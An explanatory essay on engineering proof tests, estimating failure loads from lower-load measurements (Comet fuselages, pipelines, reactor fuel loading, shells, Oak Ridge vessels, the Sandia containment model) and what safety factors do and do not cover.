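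Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows in a Comet I Fuselage*, describe a later test of this kind on another Comet, G-ALYR. They meant to repair each crack before it ran out of control, but four times they failed to, because they misjudged the crack's growth or were watching too many cracks at once. One crack ran about 15 feet. This kind of failure had destroyed an aircraft in flight, but in the test they were able to repair the fuselage each time and continue, reaching 11,319 pressure cycles in all.

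Water can't be used in every test, and it doesn't reproduce every danger. Some rocket parts carry high-pressure hydrogen, which makes certain metals brittle. Chell and colleagues note that a test in hydrogen may be the only way to show that such a part would survive, but that the risk of explosion may make the test impractical.

Engineers can reduce the risk of testing with gas by using a lower pressure. *Evaluating Stability of Defects*, a guide for inspectors of US gas pipelines, compares a water test at 1.25 times the maximum operating pressure with a gas test at 1.1 times. This fits the rule that the best proof load falls as c_t rises. But a lower proof load gives weaker evidence. In the guide's example, a flaw that only just survived the water test would take at least 111 years to grow to failure, compared with 45 years after the gas test.

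Keeping people away during a test is simple and often prevents the worst losses, but it doesn't protect the equipment. Designers can also make failure less likely. Venter and Scotti, in *Accounting for Proof Test Data in a Reliability Based Design Optimization Framework*, propose choosing a part's dimensions and proof load together, with an upper limit on the chance that the part fails its test. If a failed test would be extremely costly, the designer lowers that limit and accepts a heavier part. Fewer parts are then weak enough to fail the test, and more of the part's safety comes from the extra metal.

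### Damage done by the test

Venter and Scotti assume that a part that passes its test is unharmed, and they call this assumption critical. Even slight damage matters because it can affect every survivor, while the test's benefit comes only from removing the few weak units. If a test at 70 damaged the surviving beams enough to raise their probability of failing in service from 0.0005 back to the 0.0028 of an untested beam, the test would have no benefit, even if the broken beams cost nothing.

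A proof load can lengthen cracks, use up some of a metal's ability to stretch and leave harmful stresses behind when it is removed. But Smith notes that local yielding during a pressure test can relieve the stresses left by welding, and Chell and colleagues add that a proof load can blunt the tip of a crack, which slows its later growth.

The rocket-engine maker Rocketdyne found that ductile parts loaded several times in a proof test survived better in service than parts loaded once, even though the extra cycles should do more damage. Chell and colleagues argue that only a statistical analysis can explain such a result. Repeated loading makes cracks grow in all the parts, but it can also break enough of the worst ones to leave the remaining group safer.

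#### Pressure reversals

Pipelines provide the clearest evidence that a proof test can weaken something without breaking it. In a "pressure reversal", a pipe that has held one pressure later fails at a lower one. Oil & Gas Journal's *HYDROSTATIC TESTING-1* explains that a flaw in ordinary pipe steel begins to tear before it fails, and if it is close enough to failure, it keeps tearing even when the pressure stops rising. Releasing the pressure then squeezes the torn metal, which leaves it less able to stretch, so the flaw may fail at a lower pressure next time.

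A proof test can leave a pipe weaker when one flaw breaks and the operator releases the pressure to repair it while another flaw is about to fail. *Evaluating Stability of Defects* lists 47 repeat breaks from water tests on 237 miles of pipe. In 19 of them, the pipe broke below the highest pressure it had already held. The largest drop was 60 pounds per square inch (psi), about 3 percent of the target pressure of 1,794 psi.

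The guide fits a normal distribution to these 47 differences to estimate the chance that a pipe would fail at its operating pressure the next time it is filled. A separate calculation for a different pipe gives the shortest time in which fluctuating pressure could make a surviving flaw grow to failure.

| Test pressure divided by maximum operating pressure | Chance of failure from a pressure reversal | Shortest time to failure from crack growth (years) |
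|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 in 109 trillion | 111 |
| 1.18 | 1 in 170 million | 77 |
| 1.10 | 1 in 2,200 | 45 |
| 1.04 | 1 in 18 | 23 |

The figure of 1 in 109 trillion is not credible as a measured risk, because it assumes that the normal distribution still holds 8.5 standard deviations from the mean, while the largest drop among the 47 breaks was less than two standard deviations from it. The general pattern is more trustworthy. A flaw damaged by the test was close to failing at the proof pressure, so the further the operating pressure is below the proof pressure, the more strength the flaw would have to lose before it failed in service. A test just above operating pressure could therefore be worse than a more severe one, since it might damage flaws and leave little margin for the damage.

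Kolovich and Kiefner (2013), in *Effectiveness of Hydrostatic Testing for Assessing the Integrity of ERW and Flash-weld Pipe Seams*, give the same advice, based on records of 2,096 miles of pipelines carrying hazardous liquids. They consider a dangerous pressure reversal extremely unlikely, and recommend the highest practicable ratio of test pressure to operating pressure to reduce the risk further. But tested pipes can also fail in other ways. In one of their cases, a pipeline split along its seam a month after a test at roughly 1.4 times its maximum operating pressure. They suggest that early failures on this line might have come from fatigue or accidental excess pressure, but can't say which.

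#### The Starship tank

The same question arose in June 2025, when an upper stage of SpaceX's Starship rocket exploded on a test stand in Texas during propellant loading for an engine test. SpacePolicyOnline's *On-Pad Explosion Deals Another Setback to Starship* (2025) quotes Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, as saying, based on preliminary data, that a nitrogen tank in the payload bay "failed below its proof pressure". The tank was a type wrapped in composite material for strength.

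SpaceX's investigation confirmed that this tank caused the explosion. It attributed the failure to "undetectable or under-screened damage", according to *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures*. Such damage would explain how a tank could fail below a pressure it had previously held, but the phrase doesn't establish when the damage happened. If the tank was knocked after the proof test, the test result was correct at the time but no longer applied. If the test itself caused the damage, the accident would be similar to a pressure reversal.

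SpaceX's remedies address several of these possibilities. According to Astronomy's *SpaceX dissects Starship issues ahead of Flight 10*, the company planned to lower the pressure in these tanks, inspect them more strictly before flight, use a better method of finding damage and add a protective cover that helps reveal it. Everyone was safe, but the explosion destroyed the vehicle and badly damaged the test site.

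### How an overload misled the makers of the Comet

The Comet's makers had a different problem, because their proof test improved the metal. Rules at the time required proof testing the fuselage to 1.33 times its working pressure of about 8.25 psi. According to the FAA, de Havilland chose to go further, pressurizing a prototype fuselage about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure, then about 2,000 times to slightly above working pressure. The company had calculated the average stress near the window corners but trusted tests more than further calculation.

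In 1953, when Comets were already carrying passengers, new rules began to call for fatigue tests of pressurised fuselages. De Havilland tested the same prototype, which lasted another 16,000 cycles before it failed from cracks at a window corner. The company expected an aircraft to make only 10,000 flights, so this looked like an ample margin. The following year, two Comets broke up after 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights.

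The overload had made the metal yield at the window corners, where the stress was highest. This "cold-working" improved its resistance to fatigue. Yielding there can also leave the metal in compression once the load is removed, which slows crack growth. De Havilland had used the prototype to represent the production aircraft, but those had never carried twice their working pressure, so their window corners had neither advantage.

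The overload was probably not the whole explanation, as later tests on two other Comets show.

| Fuselage | History | Pressure cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Overloaded to twice working pressure, then pressure cycles | 16,000 to failure, after about 2,000 earlier cycles |
| G-ALYR | 747 flights, then pressure cycles in a water tank | 6,042 when the first crack was about to run |
| G-ALYU | 1,230 flights, then pressure and wing loads in a water tank | about 3,060 to failure |
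| G-ALYP | Airline service, lost near Elba | 1,290 to failure |
| G-ALYY | Airline service, lost near Naples | 900 to failure |

G-ALYR lasted about twice as long as G-ALYU, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast. Atkinson and colleagues conclude that tests with pressure alone make a fuselage seem more durable than it is, because aircraft in service also carry flight and landing loads. The prototype lasted about three times as long as G-ALYR, and the overload is the most obvious reason. These are rough comparisons between single aircraft, and Atkinson and colleagues call their data too meagre for reliable analysis. The aircraft lost near Elba and Naples failed even sooner than G-ALYU, so variation between aircraft may also explain some of these differences.

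In 1956, British rules began to require that the fatigue test use a complete pressure cabin that had not been through a strength test.

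## Estimating a failure point without breaking the real structure

De Havilland broke a real fuselage and still misjudged how long the others would last, because the test fuselage had a different history. Engineers who can't break even one real structure have to infer even more.

Engineers can load the real structure partway, measure its response and extrapolate to failure. They then assume that the response changes before failure and that they know the pattern of change well enough to project it. Alternatively, they can break a stand-in, such as a scale model, and calculate from the result how the real structure would behave. Here they assume that both would fail in the same way and that the calculation accounts for every difference that matters.

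### Extrapolating from lower loads

A slender column under a heavy load usually fails by buckling, bowing sideways and giving way at a load well below the one that would crush it. Real columns are never perfectly straight, so they start to bow under any load, and they bow faster as the load approaches the buckling load. In 1932 the British engineer Richard Southwell published a way to find the buckling load from this early bowing.

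Suppose a column that can turn freely at both ends has an initial bow of δ₀ at mid-height, and a load P pushes it out by a further δ. The load now bends the column at mid-height with a moment of P(δ + δ₀). The column springs back in proportion to δ, the part of the bow that the load has added. At the buckling load P_cr, a perfectly straight column would balance at any small deflection δ, so the moment with which it springs back must equal P_cr × δ. In equilibrium the two moments are equal:

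P(δ + δ₀) = P_cr × δ.

Dividing both sides by P × P_cr gives

δ/P = δ/P_cr + δ₀/P_cr.

An engineer who plots δ/P against δ, which is called a Southwell plot, should therefore get a straight line with a slope of 1/P_cr. If a column with an initial bow of 1 mm deflects a further 0.667 mm at a load of 40 and 1.5 mm at a load of 60, the values of δ/P are 0.0167 and 0.025. The slope is (0.025 − 0.0167) / (1.5 − 0.667), or 0.01, so the buckling load is 100. The engineer can find this without loading the column above 60 or knowing its initial bow.

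Readings taken far below the buckling load are much less useful. At loads of 10 and 20, the same column would move 0.111 and 0.250 mm. Those readings give the right estimate if the gauge is perfect, but if the first is wrong by 0.01 mm, the estimate becomes 62 or about 330, depending on the direction of the error. The same error in the reading at 40 would change the estimate only to 98 or 102. To get a good estimate, the engineer has to load the column fairly close to failure.

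The derivation also treats the column as perfectly elastic. If the steel starts to yield at a load of 80, the column will fail before the load reaches 100, and the readings at 40 and 60 will contain no sign of this.

#### Adding fuel to a reactor

Operators have a similar problem when they add fuel to a nuclear reactor. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Let k be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. While k is below 1, every chain of splitting atoms dies out. When k reaches 1, the reactor is critical, meaning the reaction sustains itself. Operators eventually want to reach that point, but with the controls ready. Reaching it unexpectedly while adding fuel can cause a dangerous burst of radiation.

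During loading, a small source supplies neutrons to the core. Each source neutron leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is called the multiplication, M. As k approaches 1, M grows without limit, which makes it awkward to extrapolate, but its inverse, 1/M = 1 − k, falls to zero. Operators estimate M by dividing a detector's neutron count rate by its rate before they loaded any fuel, then plot 1/M against the amount of fuel.

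If 1/M is 0.5 with 20 units of fuel and 0.25 with 30, a straight line through the readings reaches zero at 40. The operators add only part of the predicted remainder, such as half, then take another reading at 35 and redraw the line. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago used this kind of plot to predict when the first reactor would become critical as they built it layer by layer.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the detector is in the wrong place. Suppose it is so close to the source that four-fifths of the neutrons it counts at the start come straight from the source, and that these keep arriving at the same rate. The values of 1/M would then be 0.833 at 20 units and 0.625 at 30. A straight line through those points would reach zero at 60, although the reactor would still become critical at 40. Operators who added half of the predicted remainder would go to 45 and pass the critical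 point. Operators could spot the error beforehand because 1/M falls by 0.008 per unit over the first 20 units and by 0.021 per unit over the next 10. When the plot bends downwards, a straight line overestimates the safe amount. Operators therefore use more than one detector and act on the lowest estimate.

#### Stop criteria on bridges

Bridge engineers seldom have an equation as simple as these. They raise the load in small steps and decide beforehand which readings would make them stop. De Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues (2024), in *Structural reliability updating using monitoring data from in-situ load testing*, point out that the crew usually can't judge a bridge's condition from a raw measurement of movement or crack width. They need a stop criterion to interpret it. For example, engineers can calculate how far the steel in a slab will stretch before it yields, and set the limit somewhat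 below that.

Engineers can also watch for a change in stiffness. If a bridge sinks by 1 mm in each of the first four load steps and by 1.5 mm in the fifth, it has become about a third less stiff. Some loss of stiffness is normal as concrete cracks, so the engineers need to know what kind of damage to expect. A limit on the stretch of the steel at mid-span may prevent a bending failure, but it gives little protection against a shear failure.

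If a proof load test stops early, the bridge's owner may have to limit vehicle weights, renovate the bridge or replace it, depending on the load reached and the kind of distress the crew saw (de Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues, 2023, *Proof Load Testing Method by the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials*).

The calculation behind the standard US proof load sets a bridge's strength at 12 percent above the target load if the bridge reaches that load without distress. The factor came from design practice, where average strengths are higher than the nominal strengths designers use. De Vries and colleagues call its use here speculative. Engineers need another measurement to support the higher figure.

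Crack widths can give some evidence of strength, as in the slab calculation described earlier, which used five broken laboratory beams. But the relationship is loose. At a load equivalent to the slab's own weight plus 1.6 times the characteristic traffic load, the largest crack width, weighted for position, was 0.032 mm in one beam and 0.158 mm in another, according to de Vries and colleagues. At the characteristic traffic load, the curve they fitted to the crack widths gives an average ratio of strength to load of 2.07, which implies a strength of about 151 kilonewtons. At 1.6 times that traffic load, the ratio is 1.91 and the implied strength is about 183 kilonewtons. The beams can't have become stronger, so the curve must underestimate their strength at the lower loads or overestimate it at the higher ones. Underestimating the strength would at least err on the safe side.

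### Thin shells

A thin-walled cylinder, such as a drinks can, a grain silo or a rocket tank, is a much harder case than a column. The standard theory says that a perfect metal cylinder under an end load buckles at a stress of about

0.605 × E × t/r,

where E is the stiffness of the metal, t is the thickness of the wall and r is the radius. For aluminium with a radius 1,000 times the thickness, this is about 42 megapascals. Real cylinders often buckle at a small fraction of the calculated stress. NASA's guideline *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (1968), which drew on many collapsed specimens, told designers to multiply the calculated stress by

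1 − 0.901 × (1 − e^(−√(r/t)/16)).

For the aluminium cylinder this factor is 0.22, so a designer could count on only about 9.5 megapascals. For a thicker-walled cylinder, with a radius 100 times its wall thickness, the factor is 0.58.

Small dents cause most of the difference. A column that has begun to bow can still carry almost its full buckling load, but a shell loses stiffness as a dent deepens, which makes the dent deepen further. The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out the theory of this in the 1940s. In its simplest form, it adds one term to the equation for the column:

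(1 − P/P_cr)δ − bδ² = (P/P_cr)δ₀.

Here δ₀ is the depth of the initial dent, δ is the further movement, and b measures how quickly the structure loses stiffness. When b = 0, the equation reduces to Southwell's. When b is above zero, it has a solution only up to the load at which (1 − P/P_cr)² = 4b(P/P_cr)δ₀, and the structure collapses at that load.

If P_cr = 100 and δ₀ = 1 mm, as for the column, and b is 0.125 per millimetre, the structure collapses at a load of 50. An engineer who didn't know this and made a Southwell plot would get the following estimates.

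| Loads at which the engineer takes readings | Movement (mm) | Estimated buckling load |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 0.113 and 0.261 | 85 |
| 20 and 30 | 0.261 and 0.468 | 81 |
| 30 and 40 | 0.468 and 0.800 | 75 |

At a load of 40, the structure has already reached 80 percent of its strength, and the plot still suggests that it can carry nearly twice as much. The falling estimates are a warning, but only someone who measures accurately at the right dent will see them. On a large tank, the decisive dent could be small and anywhere on the wall, and the tank as a whole may shorten almost in proportion to the load until it collapses.

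Researchers can get a clearer signal by disturbing the shell on purpose. Virot, Kreilos and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Landscape of Shell Buckling*, compressed drinks cans and pushed a small probe into the side. The can's resistance to the probe rises to a peak and then falls. If it falls to zero, the can will collapse without further pushing. The peak gets lower as the load on the can's ends increases, so researchers can measure it at several safe loads, pulling the probe back each time, and extrapolate to the load at which the peak would disappear and the shell would buckle without any push.

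Yadav, Cuccia and colleagues (2021) tried such a method in *A Nondestructive Technique for the Evaluation of Thin Cylindrical Shells' Axial Buckling Capacity*. In simulations and experiments, it predicted the buckling load accurately when they pushed at the worst imperfection. When they pushed elsewhere, it overestimated the load. An engineer with an unfamiliar shell therefore has to find its weakest place first, or probe enough places to be confident that the weakest is among them.

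### The Oak Ridge vessels

By the early 1970s, American power companies were ordering reactor pressure vessels about 15 feet across, some with steel walls nearly a foot thick. Engineers wanted to know how much pressure such a vessel could hold if it contained a large crack. Bursting full-size vessels with every combination of crack, steel and temperature was impractical, so Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee burst smaller ones, 39 inches in diameter with walls 6 inches thick.

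*Test of 6-Inch-Thick Pressure Vessels. Series 1* (Derby, Merkle and colleagues, 1974) describes the first two tests. The team made a sharp crack in the outside of each vessel, about two-fifths of the way through the wall, and pumped in water until the vessel burst. Several investigators calculated the failure pressure beforehand from the steel's toughness and the crack's size. Both vessels were made of the same type of steel, and the tests differed mainly in temperature.

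| | Vessel V-1 | Vessel V-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 130°F | 32°F |
| Depth of crack | 2.56 inches | 2.53 inches |
| Predicted failure pressure | at most 10 percent too high | about 23,000 to 29,400 psi |
| Measured failure pressure | 28,800 psi | 27,900 psi |
| Stretch of the wall opposite the crack at failure | 0.90 percent | 0.194 percent |

The predictions for V-2 ranged from about 18 percent too low to 5 percent too high. That is a good result, especially as some investigators meant their estimates to be cautious. The investigators did much worse at predicting how far the wall would stretch, with estimates for V-2 running from 0.13 percent to more than 0.4 percent.

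Pressure was easier to predict because, once the whole wall begins to yield, this steel stretches a long way for very little extra pressure. V-1 held only 3 percent more pressure than V-2 but stretched more than four times as far. A method could therefore badly misjudge how far the wall would stretch before the crack broke the vessel and still give nearly the right pressure. The agreement on pressure is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the investigators understood the fracture.

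The two vessels also broke differently. In V-1 the steel tore, and the crack opened by more than 0.88 inch before the vessel burst. V-2 broke by cleavage, a fast, flat fracture typical of cold steel, after its crack had opened by less than a tenth of an inch. Acoustic sensors monitored both vessels for cracking. They could locate a large flaw, but Derby and colleagues report that they didn't detect the approaching failure of V-2, so an engineer relying on them would not have known to stop before the vessel burst.

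Before the main tests, Oak Ridge also burst small models, with walls 0.85 inch thick, of the test vessels, which were themselves stand-ins. The cracks in the first models were considerably more severe than the one in V-1, so one method gave a poor prediction of how much energy V-1 would absorb before failing. The team later broke another model with a crack almost identical to V-1's, and the same method then gave about the right answer, but by then the team knew V-1's result. The models were also a poor guide to how far a crack would run once it started, because it stopped in some models but ran on into the ends of the larger vessel.

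In the next series, the team put cracks in welds. Bryan, Merkle and colleagues (1975), in *Test of 6-Inch-Thick Pressure Vessels. Series 2*, found that the three vessels generally behaved as expected, but the toughness of the weld metal varied enough to make predictions less certain. Two of the vessels also had cracks made in the ordinary steel, but both broke at the weld.

The team used vessel V-7 to test a prediction about the kind of failure. They gave it a 457 mm long crack that went nearly nine-tenths of the way through the 152 mm wall. Scale models and calculations indicated that the thin strip of metal behind the crack would tear and the vessel would leak without bursting. *Test of 6-In.-Thick Pressure Vessels. Series 3* (Merkle, Robinson and colleagues, 1976) reports that it did so at 147 megapascals. When the pressure fell, the torn metal closed up again and the vessel held about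 129 megapascals without leaking. The vessel could therefore have passed a proof test at 120 megapascals immediately afterwards, even with a tear right through its wall.

Pugh and Bass (2000), in *A Review of Large-Scale Fracture Experiments Relevant to Pressure Vessel Integrity*, count 12 experiments with vessels of this type. Even with large cracks, the vessels generally held three times their design pressure. The results apply most directly to new reactor vessels, because neutrons make the steel of a working vessel more brittle over the years. Oak Ridge therefore ran a later test with poor steel chosen to imitate irradiated welds, and chilled the vessel suddenly while it was under pressure. The crack grew both by tearing and by brittle fracture.

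### The Sandia containment

A reactor containment is harder to represent than a plain steel vessel because it has more parts that can fail. The containment of Unit 3 at Japan's Ohi power station is a concrete cylinder with a domed roof. Steel cables called tendons compress the concrete, and a thin inner steel liner keeps gas from escaping. Japanese contractors built a quarter-scale copy, about 16 metres tall, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. *Overpressurization Test of a 1:4-Scale Prestressed Concrete Containment Vessel Model* (Hessheimer, Klamerus and colleagues, 2003) describes how Sandia fitted the copy with nearly 1,500 sensors and loaded it to failure.

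The organisers invited other groups to predict the outcome, and 17 agreed. *Pretest Round Robin Analysis of a Prestressed Concrete Containment Vessel Model* (Luk, 2000) reported their predictions in August 2000, a month before the main test, so nobody could adjust them to fit the result.

The engineers began with a proof test at 1.125 times the design pressure of 0.39 megapascals. In late September 2000 they raised the pressure again with nitrogen, pausing to check for leaks. At the first check, at 1.5 times design pressure, they calculated a leak of 0.48 percent of the gas per day. At 2.0 times they calculated only 0.003 percent, so the earlier figure was probably a measurement error. At 2.4 times, the operator of the listening equipment heard a change, and a check at 2.5 times confirmed a real leak.

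The engineers kept pumping in gas until it was escaping faster than they could replace it. The concrete and tendons were still in good condition, so they sealed the inside with a rubbery membrane, filled most of the model with water and tried again in November 2001. *Functional and Structural Failure Mode Overpressurization Tests of 1:4-Scale Prestressed Concrete Containment Vessel Model* (Hessheimer, Shibata and Costello, 2003) gives the measurements from both tests.

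| Pressure (multiples of design pressure) | What happened | Average stretch around the cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Leak of about 1.6 percent of the gas per day | 0.18 percent |
| 3.3 | Leak of nearly 1,000 percent per day, which ended the first test | 0.4 percent |
| 3.63 | Highest pressure in the second test | 1.02 percent |
| 3.57 | Last measurement before the cylinder broke open | 1.65 percent |

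The strength of this model depends on what counts as failure. A containment has to keep radioactive gas in, and by that standard the model failed at about 2.5 times design pressure. If only collapse counts, it failed at 3.63 times design pressure. A different part of the structure fails in each case, so an engineer must choose a definition of failure before deciding what to calculate or measure.

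After the first test, the engineers found 26 tears in the liner, all at vertical welds made on site. Fabrication faults had contributed to nearly all of them. A calculation based on the drawings would have left out those faults, however carefully it represented the concrete and tendons. Dameron, Rashid and Hessheimer later returned to the calculations in *Posttest Analysis of a 1:4-Scale Prestressed Concrete Containment Vessel Model*, partly to examine any kinds of failure that the earlier analysis had not explicitly predicted.

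Extrapolating from the sensors would also have been unreliable unless they were in the right places. At 3.3 times design pressure, the cylinder had stretched by 0.4 percent on average, but parts of the liner had stretched by almost 6.5 percent. Even the collapse was hard to predict from the average until late. A straight line through the averages at 2.5 and 3.3 times design pressure would predict a stretch of 0.49 percent at 3.63 times, less than half of what the engineers measured.

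The clearest warning of collapse was the sound of wires snapping in the tendons. The listening equipment picked up 57 definite or probable breaks, all in the six and a half minutes before the collapse, and they became more frequent just before the end.

Hessheimer and colleagues warn against treating these figures as the strength of the real containment at Ohi or any other plant. Construction details affected the model's strength, so anyone estimating the strength of a real containment must examine how that containment was built.

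### When to trust the estimate

An engineer who extrapolates from lower loads needs a signal that changes early enough to act on. At Sandia, the wires began to snap after the pressure passed 3.3 times design pressure, about nine-tenths of the pressure that broke the model. A crew that raised the pressure in steps of 0.1 times design pressure, stopping to listen after each one, might have stopped in time, but steps of 0.5 could have taken it from 3.3 past the breaking point. The steps have to be smaller than the gap between the first warning and failure, and engineers usually learn the size of that gap by breaking similar structures. Even very small steps would not have helped a crew that was only listening to V-2, which gave no audible warning.

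The way the structure fails must also stay the same from the last reading to the failure point, and the stand-in must fail the same way as the real structure. At Oak Ridge, a difference of about 100°F was enough to change tearing into cleavage. The metal's history can matter just as much. *Validation of Fracture Assessment Procedures through Full-Scale Testing* (Hadley and Moore, 2006) describes a cracked, welded steel plate that broke at −70°C under a stress of 136 megapascals. A similar plate, which engineers had first proof loaded at room temperature, held 345 megapascals at −70°C. Engineers who used the second plate as a stand-in for a structure that had never been proof loaded would have estimated a strength at least two and a half times too high.

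Sometimes the difference is in a small region that the calculation ignores. Pugh and Bass describe a French test in which engineers bent a steel beam that had a crack beneath its stainless steel coating. The break started in metal that the heat of welding had altered. The calculated toughness there was well below the lowest value expected for the main steel. An engineer who had used the main steel's toughness there would have overestimated the load needed to start the break.

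Bryan and colleagues argue that engineers can trust a fracture analysis to predict failure only as far as tests or experience with structures of suitable size have confirmed it. Hadley and Moore compared two related European procedures with the results of about 300 large-scale tests. The procedures assess how close a cracked structure is to brittle fracture and to collapse through yielding of the remaining metal, and they set a limit on the combination. In every test Hadley and Moore examined, the specimen failed beyond that limit.

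That is strong evidence that the procedures are cautious when engineers give them suitable data, but weaker evidence that they can locate a failure point. Hadley and Moore did the calculations after the tests, some of which were 20 years old, and deliberately used low values for toughness. The calculated load limit also depended heavily on the toughness data. One plate failed at 3.44 times the load allowed by the simplest version of the procedure, which estimated toughness from a routine impact test. The ratio fell to 1.17 when they used toughness measured on standard cracked specimens, and to 1.00 when they used specimens whose shallow cracks better matched conditions in the plate.

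More detailed calculations don't always get that close. In a Japanese test described by Pugh and Bass, engineers cooled one side of a hot, cracked steel plate while pulling and bending it. They had calculated that the crack would grow by 2.5 mm at its deepest point, but it grew by 0.9 mm. A finer calculation afterwards, using the same data for the steel, reduced the estimate only to 2.0 mm. This error was on the safe side, but the one at the welded edge of the French beam would not have been.

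A ratio of 1.00 is an excellent result for a failure prediction, but it also means that a plate loaded to the calculated limit would have been about to break. Designers therefore apply a safety factor even to very good predictions.

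## What a safety factor covers and what it does not

A designer who makes a beam strong enough for twice its expected load could be allowing for any of three problems. The load may be unusually heavy or the steel unusually weak. The calculation may be wrong, as the standard theory was for thin shells. Or the beam may fail in a way the designer never considered. Extra steel protects well against ordinary variation in load and material, and fairly well against small errors in the calculation, but it may do nothing against an unforeseen kind of failure.

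Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) gives the standard list of five things engineers use safety factors to offset: higher loads than expected, worse material than expected, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can measure how loads and materials vary by recording loads and breaking specimens, but they have no such data on mistakes they haven't noticed.

### Scatter in loads and strengths

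The steel beams in the earlier example have an average strength of 100 and meet an average load of 50, so the factor between the averages is 2. With standard deviations of 15 for strength and 10 for load, about 1 beam in 360 fails. Suppose a second builder buys more uniform beams, with a standard deviation of 10, for a building whose loads have a standard deviation of 5. The factor is still 2, but the standard deviation of strength minus load falls from about 18 to about 11, and the chance of failure falls to about 1 in 260,000, about 700 times lower. To match that chance, the first builder would need an average strength of about 131, a factor of 2.6.

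Designers partly avoid this problem by applying the factor to a high estimate of the load and a low estimate of the strength. Venter and Scotti use a limit load three standard deviations above the average and an allowable strength three standard deviations below it. The first builder's beams have a limit load of 80 and an allowable strength of 55, so by this method they are too weak even before any safety factor is applied. The second builder's figures are 65 and 70, a strength-to-load ratio of 1.08. Beams with an average factor of 2 can therefore fall well short of a spacecraft factor of 1.4.

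These failure probabilities are less reliable than they look because they depend on the tails of the distributions, where there are hardly any data. Suppose strength follows a lognormal distribution, which is slightly lopsided, instead of a normal one, with the same mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15. The chance that a beam is weaker than 85 barely changes, from 15.9 to 15.5 percent, but the chance that it is weaker than 50 falls from about 1 in 2,300 to about 1 in 410,000. A builder who broke a few dozen beams could seldom tell which distribution was right. Hansson calls this a major reason engineers often use safety factors even for variation they would, in theory, prefer to treat statistically.

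### Errors in the calculation

A safety factor can make up for a small error in a calculation. At Oak Ridge, the highest prediction for vessel V-2 was 5 percent above the pressure that burst it, and any ordinary safety factor would have covered that. For the thin aluminium cylinder described earlier, though, theory can overestimate the strength by a factor of about 4.5. Engineers correct for that separately, before they apply a safety factor. ECSS (2019), the European space standards body, also defines a separate "model factor" to account for how well mathematical models represent the structure.

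Engineers disagree about whether the safety factor should cover such errors. Venter and Scotti include inaccurate stress predictions, variable materials and uneven workmanship among the uncertainties it has historically covered. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, say the standard factor of 1.5 for aircraft covers none of these. In their view, it is meant to cover loads above limit load, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance.

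Extra metal helps whatever the reason it is needed. Zipay and colleagues accept that it sometimes saves a badly made part, but they object to relying on it for that. If a modelling error has taken away 20 percent of the strength of an aircraft with a factor of 1.5, the aircraft can carry only 1.2 times limit load when it meets a violent gust. Such gusts are rare, but in 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Gotemba, Japan, in turbulence that loaded it considerably beyond its design limit, according to a report that Zipay and colleagues quote.

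Good practice is therefore to correct for known differences between the test and service, and to keep the safety factor for unknown ones. *Best Practices, Lessons Learned, and Examples on the Application of Damage Tolerance*, by Goyal, Rome and colleagues, describes a bonded spacecraft part whose adhesive would be 12 percent weaker in the heat of flight than at room temperature. Engineers proof tested the part at room temperature but raised the load above the usual 1.2 times limit load to allow for the lost strength.

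The history of the 1.5 factor makes it hard to say exactly what it covers. The US Air Corps adopted it in 1930. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, note that nobody could justify it statistically at the time, but aircraft that seemed to have roughly that factor were flying safely. Those aircraft presumably had some modelling errors and poor rivets, and flew through gusts. Their record supports the factor as a whole for aircraft built with similar care, but it can't show how much of the factor any one of these problems used up.

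### Failures that nobody foresaw

A safety factor usually protects against one kind of failure. Engineers may use one factor against permanent stretching and another against fatigue, which depends on both the size of a load and how often it is repeated. For fatigue, NASA requires spacecraft structures made of well-understood materials to last at least four times their service life. The two Comets broke up from fatigue even though the prototype had held twice its working pressure. A stronger fuselage would have had lower stresses and probably a longer life, but a factor of 2 on pressure did not guarantee any particular factor on the number of flights.

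In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Hansson argues that such gaps in knowledge are a reason to keep safety factors. Engineers can estimate how likely a component is to fail if they have seen many similar components fail, but they can't do this for a kind of failure nobody has imagined. Nor can they easily include in a calculation the chance that the calculation is wrong. In *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006) draw the same distinction between variability, which statistics can describe, and uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, which toxicologists also face when they set safe doses. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that the two methods complement each other. They find probabilistic analysis useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but think that in most applications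 it can't give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability.

Hansson illustrates the point with an imaginary ship whose builder has calculated that it is almost certain not to sink. By that calculation, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they were expected to save. Hansson would fit them anyway, because the calculation might be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. This strong argument for lifeboats is weaker for safety factors, because a thicker hull helps against only some causes of sinking, while lifeboats help whatever the cause.

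Probabilistic designers reply that the same safety factor can correspond to very different risks, as it does for the two sets of beams. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) argues that safety factors typically make designs too cautious, but that a badly chosen factor can also make them unreliable. Too much caution makes aircraft heavier; Modlin and Zipay estimate that reducing an aircraft's factor from 1.5 to 1.25 would save about 10.5 percent of its structural weight. Probabilistic designers also argue that their methods can account for ignorance. In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder holds that a Bayesian analysis, which treats probability as a degree of belief, should in principle handle every uncertainty, though in practice engineers still add other protections.

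The second builder calculated a 1 in 260,000 chance of failure. Suppose the builder also thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation has missed something serious, and that 1 beam in 10 will fail if it has. The overall probability of failure is then about 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If the chance of a serious oversight is only 0.1 percent, the overall probability is about 1 in 10,000. In both cases, almost all of the estimated risk comes from a guess about oversights, and the statistics about steel hardly affect it.

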